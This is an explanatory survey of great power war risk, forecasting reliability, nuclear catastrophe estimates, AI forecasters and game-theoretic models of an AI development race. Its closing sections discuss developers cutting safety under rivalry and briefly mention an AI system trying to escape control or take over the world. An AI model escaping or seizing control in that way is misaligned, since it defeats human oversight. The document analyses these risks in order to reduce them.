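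The psychologist Steven Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature* is the best-known defence of the view that major war has become less likely. Supporters of this view offer several explanations, and nuclear deterrence is probably the strongest. Nuclear-armed states have much more to lose from fighting each other, and most specialists accept that this makes war between them much rarer. But India and Pakistan fought a small war in 1999, when both had nuclear weapons, and nuclear-armed states still get into crises with each other.

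Trade probably helps too, but less. In 2003, the political scientists John Oneal and Bruce Russett, with a colleague, estimated that raising trade between two countries from the 10th percentile to the 90th reduces their risk of a deadly dispute by 32%. That effect is too small to explain the whole Long Peace, and trade was at a record high just before the First World War. Democracies very rarely fight each other, but this cannot explain why the United States and the Soviet Union did not. Deterrence may also have made war rarer but deadlier, in which case fewer wars would not mean a lower overall risk.

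### Testing the two views

Great powers fought about two wars per century over the past five hundred years. If that rate still holds, the risk is about 2% a year, and the chance of getting through the 77 years from 1945 to 2022 without one was

*0.98^77 = 21%*

If the risk of great power war has not changed, the chance of a peace lasting the 81 years to the end of 2026 is 19%. Stephen Clare, who reported the 21% figure, found the Long Peace somewhat surprising on that assumption. But events with a one in five chance are common, so the Long Peace is not nearly surprising enough to reject the assumption.

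The 21% figure is the chance of 77 years of peace if the annual risk stayed at 2%, not the probability that the risk stayed the same. That probability also depends on how likely the peace would be if the risk had fallen, and on how plausible each view was to begin with. Clare assumed that any lasting change had cut the annual risk by 80%, to 0.4%. The chance of 77 years of peace would then be 0.996^77, or 73%, which is about 3.5 times as high as if the risk had not changed.

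Clare started with a 65% probability that the risk had stayed constant and a 35% probability that it had fallen. Multiplying each by the chance of peace under that view gives 0.65 × 0.21 = 0.14 for constant risk and 0.35 × 0.73 = 0.26 for a lasting fall. The evidence therefore reverses the starting probabilities, lowering constant risk to 0.14 ÷ (0.14 + 0.26), or 35%, and raising a lasting fall to 65%.

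The result depends on two judgements, the assumed 80% reduction and the starting probability. Clare tried to set the starting probability as if he did not know how long the peace had lasted. He admitted that this was hard, since people developed many of the arguments for a lasting change to explain the peace. His starting date is also open to question. If the Korean War was a great power war, the peace began in 1953, and the chance of its lasting until 2022 under constant risk rises to 25%, which slightly weakens the evidence for a change.

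### From an annual risk to a century

Small annual risks grow over time, but they do not simply add up. Eighty years at 2% a year cannot mean a 160% chance of war. If the annual risk is *p* and stays the same, then

*chance of at least one war in n years = 1 − (1 − p)^n*

For 2% a year over 80 years, this gives 1 − 0.98^80, or about 80%. Clare calculated the chance for each view and weighted the results by 35% and 65%:

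| View | 10 years | 25 years | 77 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk (2% a year) | 18% | 40% | 79% |
| Lasting change (0.4% a year) | 4% | 10% | 27% |
| Clare's weighted average | 9% | 20% | 45% |

The bottom right figure is Clare's estimate of the chance of a great power war before 2100. It is higher than the 35% he used earlier in his model of how war could lead to existential catastrophe. The same calculation at the end of 2026 gives about 43%, because more years have passed without such a war and fewer remain before 2100.

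Changing the starting probabilities affects the answer less than one might expect. Someone who began 80% confident in constant risk would get 55%, and someone who began at 40% would get 35%. Five members of Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, considered the same question and put the chance at 23.5%. That is lower than the 27% Clare's method would give someone certain that the risk had fallen by 80%, so the forecasters apparently thought it had fallen even further.

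The model gives about a 22% chance of a great power war by 2050. In his later profile for 80,000 Hours, Clare put the chance at about one in three, after also considering forecasts and the poor state of relations between the great powers. He thought anything from 10% to 50% was reasonable for the coming decades.

### Forecasts for particular wars

A base rate for all great powers does not show which of them might fight, but forecasting sites host questions about specific wars. Metaculus combines the forecasts of volunteers, Polymarket users bet real money, and Manifold users bet play money.

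*The United States and China.* In November 2025, forecasters put the chance of active warfare between the United States and China before 2027 at 2.5%. The figure appears on Metaculus beside an older question, *When will be the next "Great Power" war?* (Barnett, 2020). 80,000 Hours reported a June 2023 forecast that gave a 17% chance of war before 2035.

In November 2025, Metaculus users put the chance of a full-scale Chinese invasion of Taiwan before 1 January 2028 at 10% (casens, 2022, *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?*). In May 2026, Polymarket gave about a 7% chance of an invasion during 2026, according to dnoticias.pt's *Possível invasão de Taiwan pela China ainda em 2026 move milhões* (2026). Manifold's *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?* stood at 32% that month.

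*A blockade or a smaller attack.* Metaculus' *Will China engage in a full-scale blockade against Taiwan* (2023) gave a 40% chance of a blockade before 2030 and 70% before 2035, based on 90 forecasters. The consensus on a November 2025 question in RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* was a 1% chance that China's armed forces would "invade, blockade, or attack the main island of Taiwan" within six months. In January 2026, users of Good Judgment Open gave a 16% chance of any lethal confrontation between Chinese and Taiwanese forces before 1 October.

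*Russia and NATO.* 80,000 Hours cited a June 2023 forecast that gave a 20% chance of a war between the United States and Russia with at least 1,000 battle deaths before 2050. The United States is NATO's strongest member, but a conflict between Russia and NATO could fall outside this forecast. For example, Russian troops could fight Estonian ones without American involvement, or a clash could end after a few hundred deaths.

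### Why the numbers differ

*Is a conflict over Taiwan drawing near?*, a review of forecasts about such a conflict, points out that a complete forecast states an outcome, a likelihood and a timeframe. Headlines often omit the timeframe or describe the outcome vaguely, which makes compatible forecasts seem to conflict.

A forecast's probability can depend heavily on its deadline. In February 2026, forecasters at Sentinel, a group that monitors global risks, gave a 38% chance that the United States would strike Iran by 8 March, 66% by the end of March and 79% by the end of June. Polymarket's 7% and Manifold's 32% for an invasion of Taiwan both imply a risk of roughly 10% a year, because the first covers about eight months and the second more than three and a half years. The Metaculus forecast of 10% before 2028 is lower even after adjusting for the deadline, at about 5% a year.

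Forecasting questions also differ in which events they count. According to a quotation on Manifold, Metaculus required at least 1,000 Chinese military personnel to land on Taiwan in an attempt to take over the main island. A blockade would not count, nor would capturing a small outlying island. The Good Judgment Open question has a much lower threshold. It includes coastguards and militias, and a single deadly incident could be enough. For Iran, Polymarket's "invasion" contract pays out only if the United States launches an offensive to take territory, so even months of bombing would not trigger it.

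Forecasting questions about major wars can define them in unexpected or unclear ways. Barnett's question counted a war between any two of the ten countries with the largest military budgets as a great power war. Metaculus resolved it as "yes" in April 2024, probably because wartime spending had pushed Ukraine into the top ten, so its existing war with Russia qualified. A replacement question defines great powers by economic output, population or a permanent seat on the UN Security Council. In November 2025, its 19 forecasters gave a median date of April 2045. Samotsvety's forecasters gave 25% to a war as bad as the Second World War this century, slightly more than the 23.5% they gave to any great power war, because they were unsure whether the first question covered only great powers.

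Wording and deadlines do not explain every gap between the forecasts. If the 40% chance of a blockade before 2030 were spread evenly over time, it would be about 6% for each six months. The RAND question also covered an invasion or any other attack on the main island, so its forecast should have been at least as high, but it was 1%. The Metaculus forecasters may have expected most of the risk to come later, once China's forces were better prepared. The two groups may also have disagreed.

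Metaculus' *China Disavows Force in Taiwan Reunification?* put the chance of an invasion at 10% if China disavows the use of force and 41% if it does not, based on only 19 forecasters. A Chinese government willing to make such a statement would probably have had less intention of invading in the first place, so persuading China to make it would not necessarily cut the risk by 31 percentage points.

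An invasion might also not lead to a great power war, because the United States might stay out. Two earlier Metaculus forecasts gave a 25% chance of an invasion within ten years and a 65% chance that the United States would respond with military force to an invasion before 2035. Multiplying these gives 16%, close to the 17% that forecasters gave for a war between the United States and China. Clare's model, based on the historical rate, gives only about 10% for a war between *any* two great powers over the same period, from mid-2023 to 2035. The forecasters evidently thought war was more likely in these years than the historical rate alone implies.

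## How far can forecasts of war and political breakdown be trusted?

Forecasts of war and political breakdown are most reliable when the event is common and the deadline is near. Statistical models can identify the countries most at risk of civil war in the next year or two, and the best human forecasters do well on questions about the next few months. There is little evidence about forecasts for ten years or more ahead. There is almost none about forecasts of great power wars and nuclear attacks, because these events are too rare for anyone to have a record of predicting them.

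### Statistical models of countries

The best-known model of political breakdown comes from the Political Instability Task Force, a group of academics funded by the US Central Intelligence Agency. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) presents the model, which compares countries where a civil war or a collapse of democracy began between 1955 and 2003 with countries that stayed stable. The model classified more than 80% of cases correctly, using conditions two years before the trouble started.

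The model uses only four facts about each country: its type of government, its infant mortality (a rough measure of poverty and how well the state works), whether its neighbours are at war, and whether the state discriminates against a minority. Type of government matters most. Full democracies and full dictatorships were fairly stable, while partial democracies with hostile factions were at the greatest risk.

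Newer systems update every month. *Beyond Closed Doors* (2025), which presents an open-source framework for forecasting armed conflict, refers to two, ViEWS and Conflict Forecast. ViEWS predicts battle deaths up to three years ahead, for whole countries and for squares of land about 55 kilometres wide. Conflict Forecast sorts millions of news articles by topic and uses changes in coverage to estimate the chance that violence will break out.

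PDRI-DevLab's *Forecasting DOS Travel Advisories with Machine Learning for Peace Data* (2024) describes one such system, which a team at the University of Pennsylvania built to predict when the US State Department would issue new travel warnings. The team trained a program on past political data for each country to predict whether a warning would follow several months later. The program builds many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. The team tested it in chronological order so that it could not learn from the future. They scored its predictions both by the exact month and by a three-month window, which is easier to get right.

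### What a score of 0.95 means

Researchers usually score these systems by AUC ("area under the curve"). This is the probability that the model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen country-year (one country in one year) with instability than to a randomly chosen one without. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

*A Global Early-Warning System for Political Instability Using Machine Learning* (2026), a preprint, reports that its best model has an AUC of 0.95 and can identify risks 6 to 12 months ahead. The data cover 5,830 country-years from 2000 to 2023, of which 662 (11.4%) had an instability event.

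A high AUC may show only that instability tends to last. It is easy to predict that a country at war this year will still be at war next year. Suppose that 90% of the 662 unstable country-years followed another unstable year. The rule "next year will be like this year" would then catch 596 of them and miss the 66 new outbreaks. If conflicts end about as often as they start, the rule would also give 66 false alarms among the 5,168 stable country-years, so it would get 98.7% of those right. The AUC of a yes-or-no rule is the average of its two success rates:

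*(0.900 + 0.987) ÷ 2 = 0.94*

A rule that misses every new outbreak could therefore score almost as well as the model. The 90% figure is hypothetical, but new civil wars and collapses of government begin in only about 2% of country-years. So unless the preprint defines instability very broadly, many of its 662 events are probably continuations of earlier ones.

Other features of the preprint could make the task easier than it sounds. Its main predictors include population, income per person and the quality of government, which change slowly, so they help to distinguish Somalia from Norway but not a bad year in Somalia from a worse one. The dataset also covers 265 countries and territories, compared with the United Nations' 193 members, and small, peaceful territories are easy to classify. A harder and more useful test would score forecasts only for countries that have been at peace for several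 years.

Even if the model were that good at predicting new outbreaks, it would still give many false alarms. One pair of error rates consistent with an AUC of 0.95 is catching 80% of events while wrongly flagging 7% of quiet years. Here is what those rates would produce in 1,000 country-years:

| How often the event happens | Events | Events caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
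|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.4% of country-years | 114 | 91 | 62 | 59% |
| 2% | 20 | 16 | 69 | 19% |
| 0.2% | 2 | 1.6 | 70 | 2% |

The model is equally skilful in each row. The alarms become less trustworthy because there are so many more quiet years to get wrong.

A warning that is right 19% of the time can still be useful, because it identifies countries with nearly ten times the average risk. That may be enough for an aid agency deciding where to send staff. The models are less helpful for the United States or China, because their data come mostly from poorer and smaller states. No country as rich and powerful as either has collapsed in the period the data cover, apart perhaps from the Soviet Union.

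### Turchin's cycles

Peter Turchin, who began his career as an ecologist, looks for patterns that unfold over decades or centuries. In a 2010 letter to *Nature*, he forecast that the next decade would bring growing instability in the United States and western Europe. He expected American unrest to peak around 2020.

The forecast rests on structural-demographic theory, which Jack Goldstone, the first author of the task force's paper, had developed to explain early modern revolutions. It combines three pressures:

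*political stress = popular discontent × competition within the elite × weakness of state finances*

In Turchin's account, the process starts when workers become plentiful and their wages stagnate. The gains go to those at the top, so more people become wealthy or earn advanced degrees and expect positions of power, but the number of such positions hardly grows. Some of those who miss out turn against the system and organise the discontented. Meanwhile, the state runs up debts and becomes less able to buy support or keep order. Turchin calculates political stress by multiplying the pressures from workers, elites and the state together, so doubling all three raises it eightfold.

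Turchin also found a shorter cycle in American history. Political violence peaked around 1870, 1920 and 1970, and another fifty years would put the next peak around 2020. He suggested that people who live through such a period work to prevent another, but their grandchildren have no memory of it.

In 2020, Turchin and Andrey Korotayev reviewed the forecast using a database of political events. They found that anti-government demonstrations and riots had risen sharply during the decade in the United States, Britain and several other western European countries, and concluded that the forecast had been correct. A few months later, rioters attacked the US Capitol.

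Turchin deserves credit for publishing the forecast in advance, but its success is modest evidence for the theory. Three peaks give only two intervals from which to infer a cycle, and the peak that should have come around 1820 is missing. Protest also grew in many other parts of the world during the 2010s, which suggests causes such as social media may have contributed. Suppose someone gave the theory a 20% chance of being right, and thought a rise in unrest was 80% likely if it was right and 40% if it was wrong. After seeing the rise, they should raise the theory's chance of being right to 33%.

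In *Using AI to Model Future Societal Instability*, Zeng, Blank and Schroeder extended past trends in the United States, Sweden, India and China several decades into the future. They think the most likely outcome is a gradual decline in governments' ability to cope, rather than a political crisis, as social spending rises faster than revenue. In their main scenario, a shrinking working-age population causes a spending crisis in China and social tensions in the other three countries.

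It may be hard to tell which forecast is right, because Turchin also expects strained public finances, and a decade of budget crises and protests would fit both. Neither forecast gives the probability of a coup or a civil war by a stated date, which a government or funder would need to know.

### Human judgement over 25 years

The psychologist Philip Tetlock became known for checking experts' political forecasts against what happened. Most of his questions covered five years or less, but in 1988 and 1997 he also asked small groups about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) reports how accurate these forecasts were.

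Tetlock and colleagues asked forecasters which of about twenty countries would openly become nuclear powers, and which countries' borders would change through secession, force or negotiation. They chose these topics because both change slowly, which gave long-range forecasters a fair chance.

They measured accuracy with the Brier score:

*Brier score = (forecast probability − outcome)²*

The Brier score for a forecast is the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 90% to an event scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't.

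Specialists did better than other well-educated forecasters on questions about nuclear weapons, with an average score of 0.034 against 0.057 (lower is better). When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others, so they were not simply predicting proliferation everywhere. On questions about borders, specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, which is not a meaningful difference.

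Forecasts about both nuclear weapons and borders were less accurate over longer periods, and accuracy fell two and a half times as fast for borders. Specialists' average score on nuclear weapons (lower is better) went from 0.02 at five years to 0.05 at 25. Someone who knew in advance how many countries would change, but not which, and gave every country the same probability would have scored 0.10 on nuclear weapons over 25 years, twice the specialists' score. On borders, the same method would have scored 0.17, and the forecasters scored about 0.15.

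Tetlock and colleagues suggest that nuclear weapons may be easier to predict because the engineering is well understood. A bomb programme also takes years and leaves traces, whereas a secession can depend on one leader's decision or on how an army responds to a crowd. Wars and coups resemble border changes in this respect, so the worse result, the one for border changes, is probably a better guide to how well they can be forecast.

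The study was small and rushed. It had 13 forecasters in 1988, only four of them proliferation specialists, and 34 in 1997. They spent about a minute on each country and gave probabilities in steps of ten percentage points, so 65% of their answers were zero. Averaging the forecasts helped, especially at the 25-year horizon, where the average beat most of the individual forecasters.

The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years. Specialists gave an average of 11% and non-specialists 18%. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better, but they would have scored worse if someone had. A single outcome cannot show which estimate was closer to the true risk.

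The Brier score also penalises forecasters too lightly for dismissing catastrophes. If a disaster happens, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance gets a penalty of 0.98, and one who gave it 0.01% gets a penalty of almost exactly 1. Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score, which penalises dismissing a real danger much more than underestimating it. The same two forecasters would get penalties of 9.2 for the 0.01% forecast and 4.6 for the 1% forecast.

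### The chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of expert opinion on nuclear risk. In it, 110 experts and 41 superforecasters (people selected for a measured record of accurate short-range forecasts) estimated the probability that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert gave 5%, the median superforecaster 1%, and a sample of the American public 10%.

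Survey participants also estimated how particular events would change the risk. The median participant thought violent conflict between Russia and NATO would triple it. The median expert gave a 25% chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2030 and thought this would roughly double the risk. Experts also gave Iran a 25% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons by 2030, which they thought would raise the risk by half. Summits between rivals and another North Korean nuclear test made no difference to the median forecast.

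These answers make it possible to estimate how much each event contributes. If the overall risk is 5%, and it would be 10% after an invasion of Taiwan, then it must be about 3.3% without one:

*0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 3.3% = 5%*

Ruling out an invasion would therefore lower the risk by about 1.7 percentage points, if the invasion itself causes the extra danger. The same calculation for a conflict between Russia and NATO gives only about 0.5 of a point, because experts put the chance of that conflict at 5%. These figures are rough because they combine medians that may come from different people.

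Of six policies, participants most favoured a secure communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states. The median expert thought it would cut the risk by 25%, and the median superforecaster by 15%. "Failsafe reviews", in which each nuclear state looks for ways its weapons might be used by accident or mistake, ranked second. Experts thought all six policies together would halve the risk, and superforecasters thought they would cut it by 42%. Respondents thought a promise never to use nuclear weapons first mattered less, according to *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, the Belfer Center's summary of a later article on the survey.

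The survey had very few participants from East Asia, eastern Europe or the Middle East, where several of the conflicts it covered would take place.

### The persuasion tournament

An earlier project tested whether discussion would bring experts and superforecasters closer together. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute put 169 people into teams for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and rewarded them for accuracy and for arguments that improved others' forecasts. By the end, superforecasters and nuclear experts still gave different chances, 4% and 8% respectively, that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. For human extinction from nuclear weapons, they gave 0.074% and 0.55%.

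Forecasters disagreed partly because they used different base rates. No nuclear attack has killed a tenth of humanity, so one possible base rate is zero. Counting any hostile use of nuclear weapons instead gives one or two cases in 77 years. One team noted that the choice of base rate could change an estimate tenfold or more. Forecasters also disagreed about nuclear winter, which may explain why the groups were further apart on extinction than on catastrophe.

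The forecasts in the two studies are hard to reconcile. In 2022, superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear disaster killing about 800 million people by 2050 at 1.8%. In the later survey, superforecasters put the chance of one killing 10 million by 2045 at only 1%, although that should be much more likely. The panels were different, and the 2022 tournament took place soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, which may explain some of the gap. Even so, the mismatch suggests that a median of 1% could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

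The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the groups on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found them about equally accurate overall, so their records do not show which group to believe.

A follow-up project on AI found an even wider gap. Some of its 22 participants gave AI a 25% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, and others gave it 0.1%. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the institute's research director says that the participants spent 50 to 100 hours on the subject and understood each other's arguments, but hardly converged. Even the most informative question that would resolve by 2030 was expected to close only about one percentage point of the gap.

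One of the questions that mattered most to the worried group was whether major powers would fight a declared war lasting at least a year. Karger thinks they may have expected such a war to set off a rush of investment in AI. This shows that some well-informed people believe war and AI risk are linked, but it is not independent evidence of a link.

### Acting on a disputed number

A gap between 1% and 5% matters only if it changes the decision. The nuclear survey asked what would happen if someone spent $500 million promoting the communications network. Experts thought this would raise its chance of being built from 15% to 25%, and superforecasters from 10% to 18%. The benefit is the extra chance of building it, times the share of the risk it removes, times the risk:

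- experts: 0.10 × 0.25 × 5% = 0.125 percentage points
- superforecasters: 0.08 × 0.15 × 1% = 0.012 percentage points

For a catastrophe that kills 10 million people, the money would save 12,500 lives on average by the experts' figures, at about $40,000 each, and 1,200 by the superforecasters', at about $420,000 each. American regulators routinely accept costs of several million dollars per life saved, so they could approve the project on either estimate. A charity that can save a life for $5,000 elsewhere would reject it on both, unless it gave extra weight to the long-term effects of a nuclear war. A funder willing to pay up to $100,000 per life would approve the project on the experts' figures but reject it on the superforecasters'.

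Both groups in the comparison favoured the same two policies, even though they disagreed about the size of the risk. It may therefore be safer to use such forecasts to rank policies than to estimate total risk.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) reached a similar conclusion. In three workshops, 36 experts and skilled forecasters estimated how imaginary crises in 2029 might escalate, step by step, from 25 deaths to a nuclear attack on a US state. Their estimates varied enormously, but the exercise drew attention to two neglected ways to reduce the danger: making countries less likely to put nuclear forces on alert, and limiting escalation after a first nuclear strike.

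Leaders act on uncertain forecasts even when nobody has tested them. According to the journalist Bob Woodward, American intelligence agencies judged in 2022 that Russia would be 50% likely to use battlefield nuclear weapons if Ukraine surrounded its troops in Kherson. This fear reportedly prompted a diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow. Russia withdrew the troops before they were surrounded, so nobody can tell whether 50% was a good estimate. When eight forecasters with excellent records were asked in March 2022 for the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon in London within a month, even their answers differed by a factor of four million.

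### AI forecasters

AI systems now match or beat top human forecasters on short-range questions. ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, combines questions from forecasting sites with others generated from data, including counts of armed conflict. In October 2025, the best language model had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better; the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*). By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters (the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). In September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a four-month contest on world events, and other AIs came second and fifth (Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*).

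The top system on ForecastBench, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information on each, and combines the answers of several models. Speed is a large part of AI systems' advantage. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, describes how Preseen's system read election results in Amharic to answer a question about Ethiopia. The forecaster estimates that an AI can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week.

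There are reasonable objections to the ForecastBench result. The superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would do on today's questions. *Not So Fast*, published by Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, objects to comparing AIs with people who stopped competing two years ago. Entrants also see the current market price on some questions, and *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of 527 entrants, human or AI, had clearly beaten that price. The Metaculus Cup avoids the first problem because people and AIs competed on the same questions at the same time, though the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best. As late as May, *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's own comparisons, still had Metaculus's professional forecasters ahead of the AIs.

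Long-range skill is much harder to test. Researchers could ask a model about past events, but its training data may include the outcomes. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment in which the Brier scores of models told to pretend they didn't know the outcomes differed by 52% from those of models that really had no access to them. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) partly avoids this problem by having models reason through a war as it unfolds, using only the information available at each moment. This tests how well they follow a crisis, but not whether they could have predicted it ten years earlier.

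AI forecasters are also less proven on the questions that matter most for policy. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that a test about a year earlier had found them significantly worse at conditional forecasts, which estimate how likely one event is if another happens. Experts thought the AI forecasters had since improved but were still behind superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute is using the strategy game Freeciv to study whether AI forecasters can identify causes. Researchers can replay a game, unlike a real war, with one decision changed and see what difference it makes.

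Forecasters of both kinds have also repeatedly underestimated AI. In summer 2026, top forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI solved one within months. A forecast of how political instability will affect AI risk depends on how fast AI advances as well as on politics, so underestimating AI could make the forecast wrong even if the political part was right.

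## How do great power rivalry and the race to build AI feed each other?

Rivalry between great powers can make AI more dangerous by giving developers a reason to put speed ahead of safety. Fast progress in AI can also make the rivalry more dangerous, because a government that expects a rival to overtake it has a reason to act while it is still strong. These effects can strengthen each other through a security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes to protect itself make its rival feel less secure and respond in kind.

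For example, the United States limits sales of advanced computer chips to China to keep them out of Chinese weapons and slow China's most advanced AI work. In July 2026, Asia Times reported a consensus among Chinese commentators that more limits would only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. If the commentators are right, the limits will eventually reduce American officials' influence over Chinese AI and give them more reason to worry about it.

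Much of the fear comes from the idea that advanced AI could give one state a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate all others. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sets out the reasoning. Once AI systems can do most AI research themselves, progress speeds up and even a small lead keeps growing. The leading state then uses its AI to develop weapons and defences that no rival can match. A government that believes this will see coming second as a defeat, even if nobody has threatened it.

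### A model of cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI between teams that could be companies or countries. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

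A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a successful AI, 1 − *e* if a rival does, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster, where *e* is "enmity". At an enmity of 0, a team does not mind who wins, and at 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The model assumes that teams reach a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. If none of the *n* teams knows how capable anyone is, itself included, they all choose

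*s = μ ÷ (e × n)*

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. To see why, suppose a team makes a small cut in safety. Its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by *μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely in the 1 in *n* cases where the team would have won anyway. Teams keep cutting until the gain and the loss are equal.

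If two teams with *μ* = 1 and an enmity of 1 are both completely safe, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5% and its payoff to 0.595 × 0.9, or 0.54. The other team has the same incentive, so both keep cutting until their safety reaches 0.5. A team that then cut its safety to 0.4 would lower its payoff from 0.25 to 0.24, so they stop. Each team still wins half the time, but there is now a 50% chance of disaster.

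The result also depends on what the teams know. These are the chances of disaster for two teams with *μ* = 1:

| What teams know about capabilities | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0% |
| Their own only | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% |

Lower enmity reduces the danger in every case. Teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak has to take risks to have any chance of winning, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity. A lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.3 if enmity is 1, but 0.6 if enmity is 0.5.

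These percentages depend on the model's assumptions that the race has one winner, that only the winner's precautions matter and that safety always slows a team down, so they are not estimates of real risk. If *μ* were 2 instead of 1, making ability matter more relative to risk-taking, even two completely hostile teams that knew nothing about capabilities would choose complete safety. Teams would also tend to choose safety if customers or armies refused to use unreliable systems, since careful developers would then lose less by being careful. The teams in this model also cannot make agreements, which Armstrong and colleagues recommend as a way out of the trap.

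### Would companies race anyway?

The model also applies to companies competing within one country. Five teams with an enmity of only 0.5 have a 60% chance of disaster if nobody knows anyone's capability, compared with 50% for two teams that see each other's success as a catastrophe. Five American companies that dislike losing customers to each other might therefore cut more corners than two rival governments. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Miles Brundage, who worked on AI policy at OpenAI, argues that AI companies are already cutting corners under commercial pressure.

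Ending the rivalry between the United States and China would not end the race. However, a government can impose the same safety rules on all the companies in its own country, but not on companies abroad. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that opponents of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, often warn that rules would let competitors get ahead. Rivalry between states may do more harm by blocking regulation than by making any one company hurry.

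Rivalry can also make AI safer in some ways. A government that fears spies and cyberattacks may pay for better security at AI companies and in its own military networks, and these defences would also help against criminals or an AI system trying to escape control. But this money will not necessarily fund research on making AI systems do what people intend.

Another possible benefit of division is that states may not all make the same mistake. Suppose a joint international project would have a 20% chance of serious failure, and two separate national projects would each have the same chance independently. The chance that both fail is only 4%, but the chance that at least one fails is 36%. Separate projects are safer if the country that succeeds can contain the other's failure, which might be possible with a badly designed law but not with an AI system that could take over the world from either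 country.

### When fear of catastrophe favours a pause

In the 2013 model, nobody thinks a disaster is worse than a complete defeat. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. It models two states trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in almost every area. Each state either races, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make its AI completely safe, which slows it down. A safe win is worth 1. In a catastrophe, both states lose *C*, which can be as large as they believe it to be.

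The table uses their formulas for two equally capable states. It assumes that the winner takes everything, so a safe defeat is worth 0, and that the more advanced state is very likely to win. A state that races while its rival pauses wins 82% of the time.

| Choices | Payoff if a catastrophe costs 1 | Payoff if it costs 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| You race, your rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.08 |
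| You pause, your rival races | 0.06 | −0.43 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.33 |

If a catastrophe lowers a state's payoff by 1, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get 0.28 each, although each would have got 0.50 if both had paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is how supporters of racing see the situation, according to *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025).

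If the loss from a catastrophe is 5, each state does best by matching its rival, whether the rival pauses or races. Both states can then settle on a pause, but only if each trusts the other to keep to it. The same formulas give this result whenever the loss is between about 1.6 and 8.9. Above 8.9, each state would pause even if it knew the other was racing.

A large lead changes the outcome. Suppose one state is so far ahead that it would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice, and the harm from a catastrophe is set at 2. The leader does best by pausing, whatever its rival does. The rival does best by racing, because taking risks gives it a much better chance of catching up. It would join the pause only if the harm were above about 3.6. So a leading country can be willing to slow down and still not get a safe outcome, because its weaker rival is more willing to take risks.

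The two models disagree mainly about how bad a catastrophe seems compared with losing, and what matters is how the people in charge see it. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is growing, and cite open letters by researchers, opinion polls and the declaration that 28 countries signed at the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain. But a president can ignore all of these. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was falling behind a rival. Some people felt similarly about nuclear war during the Cold War, and said they would rather be "dead than Red".

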